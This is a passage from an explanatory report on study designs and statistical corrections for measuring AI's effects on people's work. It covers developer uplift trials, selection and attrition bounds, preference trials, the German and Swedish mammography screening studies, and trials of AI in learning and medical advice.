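| Real saving on withheld tasks | Overall saving if 10% of hours were withheld | Overall saving if 30% of hours were withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| 12%, as on the tasks with the largest forecast savings | 7% | 8% |
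| 80%, as in the invented example | 13% | 28% |

If the withheld tasks were like the most promising ones that developers did submit, they would barely change the result. They would change it a lot only if their gains from AI were far larger than those of almost any task in the trial. That is possible, because a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2 has a strong reason to keep it off the list.

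TFD also roughly estimates the combined effect of missing tasks and missing developers. It assumes that the trial missed half of each, that AI saved 7 percentage points more on the missing tasks than on the others, and that it saved the missing developers as much as it saved the best performer in the sample, 25%. Under these assumptions, AI saves about 20%. TFD chose them to favor a large saving, and points out that no such estimate can correct for data that nobody collected. The assumption that half the tasks were missing looks especially generous, since at most half of the developers reported withholding any.

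People may also refuse to work without AI for reasons other than speed. After the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on average, 69% of them kept using Cursor. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort. A developer who finds unaided work tedious might withhold the dullest tasks from the trial, whether or not AI would do them faster. The refusals are therefore good evidence that developers wanted to use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much time it saved them.

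Some problems in the second trial could have made AI look better than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "resentful demoralization", in which people who know they are missing out on AI become discouraged and try less hard. They would then take longer on the tasks done without AI, which would exaggerate how much time AI saves. Others may work harder to prove that they can match AI, which would have the opposite effect. Developers who have come to depend on AI may also be slower without it than they used to be, so part of the measured time saving would come from their lost practice.

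The time records were unreliable too. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a task takes 2 hours by hand and 3 hours with an agent, but the developer spends only 1 of those 3 hours giving instructions and checking the result. AI appears to add 50% to the task time if the developer reports 3 hours, but to cut it by 50% if they report 1. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times may not be for equivalent work.

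METR's view is plausible because developers seem to have some idea of which tasks suit AI, and they withheld the ones they thought suited it best. But METR is judging the likely direction of the bias, and the true saving could still be below the estimate.

### Bounds for unfinished tasks

Statisticians also use "bound" in a stricter sense, for a limit that follows from the data and stated assumptions. They often calculate such bounds when a trial has attrition. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

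Suppose a trial assigns developers ten tasks to do with AI and ten to do without it. They finish all ten with AI, in an average of 6 hours each. Without AI they finish only eight, in an average of 7 hours each, and abandon the other two. Comparing the finished tasks suggests that AI shortens the average task by 14%. But if the developers abandoned the two longest tasks, the 7-hour average is too low and AI saves more than 14%.

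Worst-case bounds, also called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, fill each gap with the most extreme values possible. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, explains the method. Suppose that no task could take less than 1 hour or more than 40. If the two abandoned tasks would have taken 1 hour each, the average without AI is (56 + 2) / 10 = 5.8 hours, and AI makes the work 3% slower. If they would have taken 40 hours each, the average is (56 + 80) / 10 = 13.6 hours, and AI saves 56%. Apart from chance error, the true effect for these tasks lies between those two results. This range is too wide to be very useful, and without an upper limit on how long a task can take, the possible saving would also be unlimited.

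Trimming bounds are narrower because they rely on an extra assumption. In the example, the assumption is that a developer who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI. Developers finished 100% of the tasks with AI and 80% without, so about a fifth of the finished AI tasks are ones that they would have abandoned without it. Nobody knows which, so the researcher removes two of the ten in the two most extreme ways:

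- Removing the two longest leaves an average of 5 hours, compared with 7 without AI, a saving of 29%.
- Removing the two shortest leaves an average of 7 hours, and AI saves nothing.

The saving on tasks that developers would finish either way is therefore between 0% and 29%.

The economist David Lee developed this method to study Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Researchers had randomly assigned applicants, but they could observe wages only for those with jobs, and the training affected who had a job. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) estimated that the program had raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3% at week 90, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The range was narrow because the share of missing wages was similar in the two groups. For wages after four years, his bounds ran from −3.7% to 11.2%, compared with worst-case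 bounds of −75% to 80%.

Trimming achieves this precision partly by estimating the effect for a narrower group. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the bounds apply only to people whose results researchers would observe whichever group they were assigned to. In a trial of AI, this excludes every task that a developer would finish with AI but abandon without it, and those may be the tasks where AI is most valuable.

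The method also requires assignment to affect completion in the same direction for everyone. If AI helps some developers finish their tasks but leads others to give up, the calculation can remove too few tasks and the bounds may be wrong. Similar numbers of unfinished tasks in the two groups, like the seven and six in METR's first trial, do not rule this out, because the two effects could cancel out.

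Heavy attrition can leave even trimming bounds too wide to show the direction of an effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways to structure people's work with AI, included two tasks with many more missing results in one group than in the other. For one task, the estimated effect was −4.96, and the trimming bounds were entirely negative (−7.01 to −3.34). For the other, the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90. Calculating the second set of bounds meant dropping about 29% of the results from the group with fewer missing results, and the direction of the effect depended on which ones were dropped.

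### People and tasks that never entered the trial

None of these methods can correct for tasks that a developer never submitted. Trimming uses the difference in completion rates between the groups to determine how many results to remove, and tasks withheld before the coin toss don't contribute to that difference. In the example with ten tasks, if the developer finished all seven they submitted, trimming would remove nothing and give a saving of exactly 10%, although the true figure is 31%.

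To calculate worst-case bounds, researchers need to know how much data is missing. If a researcher learned that the developer had withheld three tasks in ten, and assumed that AI could do anything from eliminating the time on those tasks to doubling it, the overall effect could be anything from a saving of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37% to an increase of 23%. Trials do not usually record the share of tasks withheld. Developers who ignore an invitation leave no task list, forecasts or times, and the researchers may not know how many of them ignored it because of AI.

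Getting better data requires a different study design. METR suggested shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, because a developer who would refuse to give up AI for half their work over several months might agree to do so for a few days. It also suggested, and later piloted, giving everyone the same fixed tasks. This prevents developers from withholding the work that suits AI best, but people can still decline to join, and the tasks may not resemble their usual work.

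Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to choose tasks based on how much they would mind doing them without AI. But someone who objects to losing AI for half their work will probably object even more to losing it completely, so METR expects this design to make selection among developers worse. It also needs more participants for the same precision. Lijo calculates that even a trial that randomized individual tasks, with data as noisy as in METR's first trial, would need about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers to reliably detect a 10% change in time.

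## Which experiments take account of what participants prefer?

Researchers can measure people's reluctance to work without AI and build it into the experiment, rather than try to overcome it. Medical researchers have long taken preferences into account, because patients often have firm views about which treatment they want. In 1989 the statistician Gerta Rücker proposed a two-stage preference trial, in which researchers first divide participants at random into two groups. People in one group choose their own treatment, and researchers randomly assign treatments to people in the other.

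Suppose such a trial takes place at the invented company where 40% of workers would adopt AI. As before, AI raises those workers' output from 12 tasks a week to 14, and would raise everyone else's from 8 to 8.5.

| Group | Average tasks a week |
|---|---|
| Free to choose | 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.4 |
| Assigned to use AI | 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 10.7 |
| Assigned to work without AI | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6 |

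All three groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. The first and third differ only because 40% of the first group use AI, so those people account for the whole gap of 0.8 tasks. The first and second differ only because the 60% who would decline AI have to use it in the second. Dividing each gap by the share of people behind it gives two effects:

effect on people who would choose AI = (10.4 − 9.6) / 0.4 = 2 tasks

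effect on people who would decline AI = (10.7 − 10.4) / 0.6 = 0.5 tasks

The researchers don't need to know who in the assigned groups would have chosen AI. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* explains the method in terms of instrumental variables, the same reasoning used to estimate the effect on compliers when a company randomly offers a tool. Unlike a random offer, a preference trial can also estimate the effect on never-takers, because it assigns some of them to use the tool.

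The smaller a group is, the less precisely the trial measures AI's effect on it. If 90% of workers would choose AI, researchers have to divide by 0.1 to find the effect on the other 10%, which multiplies the margin of error by ten.

### When getting your choice matters

People may also do better simply because they got the treatment they wanted. Rücker's model separates this effect from the effect of the treatment itself and the effect of being the kind of person who prefers it. In a trial of an AI tool, developers may be discouraged if they have to use it against their wishes, as well as if they want it and don't get it.

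The data in the example fit two explanations. In the first, AI helps the people who choose it four times as much as those who don't. In the second, AI raises everyone's output by 1.25 tasks, and getting the unwanted condition lowers it by 0.75. People who want AI then lose 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 tasks without it, and people who don't want it gain 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 with it. If a company made AI compulsory, its reluctant workers would at first gain 0.5 tasks under either explanation. If their resentment then faded, the gain would rise to 1.25 under the second explanation but stay at 0.5 under the first.

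With more than two options, the arithmetic also can't determine each tool's effect on the people who prefer it. Suppose 40% of workers choose a coding agent, 40% a chatbot and 20% no AI. Those who choose no AI average 8 tasks, and a group assigned to no AI averages 10. The other 80% must therefore average 10.5 without AI, since 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10.5 = 10. People who prefer the agent might average 12 tasks without AI and people who prefer the chatbot 9, or the other way round. If those who prefer the agent average 13 tasks with it, its effect on them could be 1 task or 4.

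Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, propose asking all participants which option they prefer before randomizing them either to choose or to be assigned. In a study of AI tools, researchers could then examine people who said they wanted AI but were assigned to work without it. This approach gives the right answer only if stated preferences are a good enough guide to real choices. Someone might say "no AI" to a researcher and still open a chatbot when a deadline is near. Knox and colleagues therefore also derive bounds on the effect for each group of choosers, and a sensitivity analysis for cases where that assumption fails.

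None of this helps with people who refuse to join. A developer who won't give up AI may stay away from a preference trial too, although the risk of losing it is one in three, if the three groups are the same size, instead of one in two. Some families object strongly to opioids in studies of children's pain, so medical researchers have proposed letting families choose between a trial that includes opioids and a linked trial that leaves them out. A study of AI might similarly let developers choose between a trial in which one group works by hand and a trial in which everyone has AI, but of different kinds.

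### Putting a price on working without AI

Asking people to choose shows which option they prefer, but not how strongly. In *Selective Trials* (2012), Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg propose experiments in which participants can influence their chance of treatment, for example through how much they are willing to pay for it.

Most developers already have AI, so researchers would probably have to pay them to give it up. Each developer could state the smallest payment they would accept for a week without it. A computer then draws a random amount between $0 and $1,000. If the amount is at least as high as the stated payment, the developer receives the amount drawn and works without AI. Otherwise, they keep AI and get nothing extra. Developers do best by answering honestly, because their answer affects only whether they give up AI, not how much they receive for doing so. Someone who exaggerates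 could miss a payment they would have accepted.

Suppose half the developers ask for $200 and half for $800.

| Payment requested | Chance of working without AI | Tasks without AI | Tasks with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 80% | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| $800 | 20% | 12 | 14 | 2 |

Among developers who asked for the same payment, only the random draw determined who kept AI, so researchers can compare those who kept it with those who gave it up at each payment level and then average the results. Comparing everyone who kept AI with everyone who gave it up would overstate the average effect, which is 1.25 tasks. Four-fifths of those who kept it asked for $800, so they average 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 14 = 12.9 tasks. Those who gave it up average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8, a gap of 4.1.

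A developer who asks for $5,000 to give up AI will always keep it in this trial, so the researchers can't measure how much it helps that person. They can still count how many such people joined and see what they would have to be paid to work without AI. These people would drop out of an ordinary trial before the researchers had any data on them.

Chassang and colleagues were mainly interested in effort. If people expect a tool to be useless, they may not bother to learn it, and a standard trial will then show a small effect even if the tool works well for people who try. Stated prices help researchers detect this, because people who would pay a lot for a tool presumably expect it to work. If only those people benefit, that would suggest that AI works better for people who make an effort, or that it suits the work these people do. The two explanations are easiest to separate if participants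 don't know which treatment they have, as with a placebo in medicine. Developers know whether they have AI, but researchers might be able to hide which of two models the developers are using.

A price also reflects things other than productivity. A developer who is short of money might accept $200 to work without AI even if it doubles their output, and another might ask for $800 only because they find writing code by hand dull.

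### How the gain changes with willingness

Economists use marginal treatment effects to describe how the gain from a treatment varies with people's willingness to take it. James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed the approach. Imagine lining up a company's workers from the keenest on AI to the most reluctant, and let U be a worker's place in the line, from 0 to 1. The marginal treatment effect at a given place u is the average gain of the workers there:

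MTE(u) = E[Y1 − Y0 | U = u]

Researchers can estimate it by randomly giving workers offers of different strengths, since each stronger offer brings in people who are less inclined to use AI. The next table returns to the company where a free licence raised AI use from 20% to 60%, and adds two more randomly chosen groups, one that can't get AI and one that receives a bonus for using it.

| Condition | Share using AI | Average tasks a week | Gain per additional user |
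|---|---|---|---|
| AI unavailable | 0% | 9.4 | |
| No offer | 20% | 10.0 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
| Free licence | 60% | 10.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 |
| Free licence and bonus | 80% | 10.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |

The gain falls from 3 tasks among the keenest fifth to 0.5 among those who need a bonus, as expected when people who gain more are more likely to choose AI. A company that had tested only the free licence would have learned the gain for only the middle 40%. Even with all four groups, it can't measure the gain for the most reluctant fifth, because they never use AI. If their average gain would be x tasks, the average effect for the whole company is 1.5 + 0.2x, which lies between 1.1 and 1.9 if x is between −2 and 2.

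The calculation relies on the same assumptions as a single offer, and a bonus adds another risk. The Chinese medical-device company that set a quota for AI queries got thousands of pointless ones, and a bonus might also lead to pointless queries. The extra "users" would then gain nothing from AI, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that reluctant workers can't benefit from it.

Researchers seem to have made little use of preference trials, selective trials or marginal treatment effects to study AI assistance. Anthropic's trial with social scientists, for example, had one free offer and one control group, which is enough to estimate one average but not how the gain varies. Randomly varying the discount would have given more points on the marginal treatment effect curve. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools,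 and how much they spent on them. The first question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up their tools, and METR did not compare work with and without AI. The answers could still help researchers choose the range of payments for a selective trial.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

Another way to deal with people who won't work without AI is to give AI to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data.) METR randomly assigned each person to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

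People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so METR puts the speed-up at 1.8 (8 / 4.4). Counting only active human time avoids the unreliable time records of METR's earlier trial, but a model could look better by running unattended for longer, and that extra time would matter to someone with a deadline or a large computing bill.

The figure of 1.8 compares how long people took to reach the same result, not how fast their scripts ran. When progress on a problem slows down, a small difference in results can correspond to a large difference in time. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 42 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 40 by the end of eight. If people with the newer model cut it to 40 minutes in 4.4 hours, their speed-up is 1.8, although their script is only two minutes faster at that point.

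Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so people who depend on it had much less reason to refuse. Some might still object to using an older model, but probably far fewer than would object to having no AI. Participants also couldn't withhold tasks, because the task was fixed.

However, this design no longer compares AI with no AI, so the pilot's result doesn't show how either model changes people's speed compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 makes them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 makes them 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 times as fast.

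Researchers could try to chain such comparisons together, from no AI to the first chatbots and on to each new model, but the errors would compound. If each of five comparisons overstated the speed-up by 10%, the total would be about 61% too high. The comparisons would also have to use the same kind of task, and a task that was suitable for testing an early chatbot may now take a coding agent a few minutes with no human help.

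For some decisions, comparing models with each other is more useful than comparing AI with no AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that studies of human uplift increasingly inform decisions about whether to deploy frontier AI. To make such a decision, a company needs to know what a new model would add to the models people already have. But a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has sped up research needs a comparison with no AI, which the pilot can't provide.

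The choice of task also matters. For a fair comparison, researchers want a task that they can grade automatically and that participants can make real progress on in a day. AI companies like to train their models on such tasks because they are easy to check. The newer model's advantage may therefore be larger on a task such as speeding up a script than on deciding which experiment to run next, though one pilot on one task can't show how much larger.

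### What other remedies fix and what they make worse

METR made several suggestions after many developers refused to work without AI, and the fixed-task pilot followed one of them. Each suggestion addresses part of the problem, but most make something else worse.

Higher pay should bring in some of the people who refused. But if METR went back to $150 an hour from $50, the same budget would buy a third as many hours of work and, if nothing else changed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide. A higher hourly rate may also do little to stop participants from withholding tasks. The participant who withheld 20-hour tasks that AI could do in 2 would have earned $1,000 for doing one by hand and $100 for doing it with AI, and still didn't want to risk having to do one by hand. Paying by the hour can also encourage people to work slowly. Paying per task would avoid this but make long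 tasks even less attractive to do by hand.

The shorter, more intensive experiments that METR suggested would also let researchers watch more closely for contamination. But a developer can postpone a dreaded task until the following week, so some tasks may still be missing from the experiment. A short trial also misses effects that take time to appear, such as the extra work of maintaining code that nobody fully understands. Someone who has relied on AI for a year will probably be slowest in their first few days without it, in which case a two-day trial would overstate how much AI helps compared with working by hand in the long run.

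Fixed tasks let researchers grade everyone's work by the same standard, which is hard when each developer brings their own. But the tasks will be new to nearly everyone. Since AI did relatively better on unfamiliar work in METR's first trial, such tasks could make it look more helpful than it is in people's normal jobs. People also can't switch to other work that AI has made quicker, so these experiments measure the speed-up on a given task rather than what METR calls uplift in value.

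Fixed tasks also make small effects hard to detect, unless researchers give each person many different tasks. Researchers can't time the same person on the same task with and without AI, because the person would remember the solution. They have to compare different people, whose speeds may vary a lot. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation / effect)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If the standard deviation is half the average time, detecting a 10% saving takes 16 × (50 / 10)² = 400 people in each group, while detecting a 50% saving takes 16.

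Randomizing people instead of tasks makes developers less selective about what they submit. It also gives people who have AI for a whole month time to reorganize their work around it, run several agents at once and take on projects they would not have tried before. Researchers can count what each person produced in the month without having to decide which minutes belonged to which task. But they then need a way to compare months spent on different kinds of work, and counting pull requests is a poor one. This design also makes refusals more likely and reduces statistical power. Having each developer alternate between weeks with and without AI could recover some of that power, but developers might then save their most tedious jobs for the weeks with AI.

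## Does choosing when to use AI distort estimates of accuracy?

When a doctor chooses which cases to ask a chatbot about, comparing the doctor's accuracy with and without it also means comparing different cases. A doctor who asks only about puzzling cases will probably make more mistakes with the chatbot than without it, even if its advice is good, while one who uses it only for routine cases will make few mistakes with it, even if it doesn't help.

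A hypothetical doctor sees 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. AI raises the doctor's accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy cases and from 50% to 60% on hard ones. The doctor consults it on 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones.

| Cases | Correct with AI | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

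AI helps with both kinds of case, yet the doctor's overall accuracy is 15 percentage points lower with it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Without AI, the doctor would have got only 58 of the 100 cases in the first column right, so AI added 9 correct diagnoses. The doctor's accuracy without AI is 24 percentage points higher for the other column because its cases were easier, so the overall difference is 9 − 24 = −15 percentage points.

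If the doctor had instead used AI on 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, accuracy would have been 88% with AI and 58% without it. AI would account for only 6 points of that 30-point gap.

Comparing easy cases with easy cases and hard cases with hard cases gives the right answer, but only if researchers know which cases were hard. Records rarely include a doctor's feeling that something doesn't fit. Comparing the same person's results with and without AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the paper does not attribute the gap to AI.

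Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the cases themselves and comparing decisions on the same case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians and 16 cases each, giving 736 pairs of decisions. The physicians could not use the model only on cases that suited it. However, the researchers left out the 11% of questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because these would have taken too long to read. The model's accuracy was similar on the excluded questions (89.6%) and the rest (86.4%), but this doesn't show whether physicians would have benefited equally from its help.

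### Breast screening in Germany

In ordinary clinical work, doctors choose which cases to use AI on. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists decided whether to use software with AI support or their usual viewer.

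Two radiologists read every examination independently. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two submitted their report through the AI software. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used AI.

The software, from the German company Vara, tags examinations that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

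The tags caused the selection problem because radiologists could see them before deciding which software to use. Some told the researchers that they read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software lacked a zoom function useful for suspicious images for part of the study, and because meetings to discuss suspicious findings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer.

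As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Using AI on easy cases made it look better in the doctor example but worse in PRAIM, because PRAIM counted the cancers that radiologists found, and the AI group had fewer to find.

The researchers had not anticipated this "reading behaviour bias" and had to change their analysis. The software had rated every examination, including those that radiologists read without seeing the rating. The researchers could therefore estimate how likely each pair of radiologists was to use AI on an examination with a normal tag and on one without. They used overlap weighting, a form of propensity-score weighting that gives most weight to examinations where either choice was about equally likely. For example, if a pair used AI on 80 of 100 examinations tagged normal, each of the 80 would count as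 0.2 and each of the other 20 as 0.8, so both groups would have a total weight of 16.

| PRAIM results per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Women recalled for more tests, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Women recalled for more tests, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

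Weighting more than doubled the estimated gain in cancers found and removed an apparent large rise in recalls. The tags can't explain the raw difference in recalls, since a group with more normal-looking examinations should have had fewer recalls. A likely reason is that the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. If so, the raw figures contained two selection biases, one from the choice of cases and one from differences between radiologists.

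### How far to trust the correction

To test their result, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the women's age, breast density and screening history, which left the estimate at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo test, which gave a difference of 0.8%, and took this as a sign that no bias remained. But the interval around that difference ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the estimated benefit is still possible.

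The correction also treated all examinations without a normal tag alike, although some looked far more suspicious than others. The AI rated 3.7% of these examinations as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. These percentages are unadjusted, and the difference might disappear after accounting for who read which examinations. If it remained, the AI group would have had slightly more cancers to find, and the 17.6% would be somewhat too high.

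The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on comparing the groups. Its alerts led radiologists to change their minds about 1,077 examinations, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. These cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted gain of 1.0. The researchers say they would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

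AI may also have caused radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among examinations tagged normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, so the rate with AI was a little over half the control rate. Radiologists may have trusted the tag too much, but the counts would also fit if they had opened a few tagged examinations, seen something odd and switched to their usual viewer, which would have moved those cancers into the control group.

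Selection affects the reading times too. Radiologists using the AI software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. They would probably have read the normal-looking ones faster anyway, and the researchers could not time the control group.

### The randomized trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

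AI had a different role than in Germany. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, it scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a gain of 29%. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes as not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

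Counting the cancers found at screening leaves out the ones that radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, follows from the two rates:

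sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

sensitivity without AI = 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggested. The news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% is the relative difference between rates of 1.55 and 1.76, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial did achieve its main aim of showing that AI made interval cancers at most 20% more common.

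Sensitivity can also rise even if AI prevents no interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, finding 6.4 cancers at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The expert panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding, because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

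### What the two studies have in common

Both studies found at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The Swedish study was a randomized trial of a similar tool, so its result makes it harder to dismiss the German one as a product of radiologists' choices.

But MASAI can't confirm that the German weighting gave the right number. PRAIM's gain was 8% before weighting and 17.6% after, and both are in the same direction as MASAI's 29%. The true effect in Germany could be any of these three figures without contradicting the Swedish trial. The two studies used different AI systems, and in Germany two radiologists still read every examination. Half the women in the Swedish trial were under 54, while the German program screens women from 50 to 69.

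The extra cancers may also have differed in kind between PRAIM and MASAI. In PRAIM, more than half of the weighted gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The gain in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive. LaLonde could test statistical corrections against an experiment because both concerned the same job-training program. A similar test of PRAIM would require randomizing the use of Vara's software at the German sites.

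### Comparing styles of use within a trial

Even after successful randomization, selection bias can return if researchers compare participants by how they chose to use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

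Shen and Tamkin needed several attempts to get a control group to work without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. The 17-point gap therefore compares randomly assigned groups, though only for these programmers and this task.

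The researchers then watched the recordings and sorted the AI group into six styles of use:

| Style | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% |
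| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the control group, and the twelve in the last three averaged 33%. Because people were not randomly assigned to these styles, the difference does not show that AI does no harm to learning if people ask for explanations. Programmers who ask conceptual questions may be more curious or experienced, and might have scored well without AI. People who were already confused may have turned to AI for repeated debugging, in which case poor understanding led to the style of use.

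The control group must have contained similar people, but their recordings don't show how they would have used an assistant. Two very different explanations therefore fit the scores:

| Group | Score with AI | Without AI, if everyone is alike | Effect of AI | Without AI, if the askers are stronger | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for explanations or concepts | 69% | 67% | +2 points | 85% | −16 points |
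| Delegated or relied on AI to debug | 33% | 67% | −34 points | 49% | −16 points |

In both explanations, the control group averages 67%. In the first, delegating causes all the harm and asking questions prevents it. In the second, AI harms everyone equally, so telling delegators to ask more questions might not help.

The groups are also tiny, and the researchers used the quiz results to class each style as high- or low-scoring. The top three of the six groups would therefore outscore the bottom three even if the groups differed only by chance.

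Shen and Tamkin noticed this kind of selection elsewhere in their data. The control group spent more time actively coding than the AI group and scored higher. Within each group, however, people who spent more time coding scored lower. The researchers attribute this to experienced programmers knowing more and needing less time.

Accounts of the trial differ in how strongly they link the styles of AI use to learning. Anthropic says in its summary that the analysis of these styles "does not draw a causal link", while the paper's abstract describes three of them as ones that "preserve learning outcomes". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, takes the scores to suggest that the way people use AI "determines the learning outcome". The technology site The Decoder told readers that developers who ask for explanations "can keep learning effectively".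 This may be good advice, but the trial did not test whether asking for explanations helps developers learn.

A larger sample would not remove the self-selection. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and linked their practice records to contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with people learning more when AI supplements their practice than when it replaces it, but these programmers also chose how to practice. Researchers would have to randomly assign some AI users to ask for explanations to find out whether doing so protects learning.

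### Members of the public and medical chatbots

Participants in a trial may also use AI badly, which can make its benefit far smaller than the model's own accuracy suggests. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

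Participants also received their scenarios at random, and everyone in the chatbot groups had to consult the chatbot at least once, so neither the choice of cases nor the choice to use AI could bias the comparison.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The chatbot groups correctly identified what to do next less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

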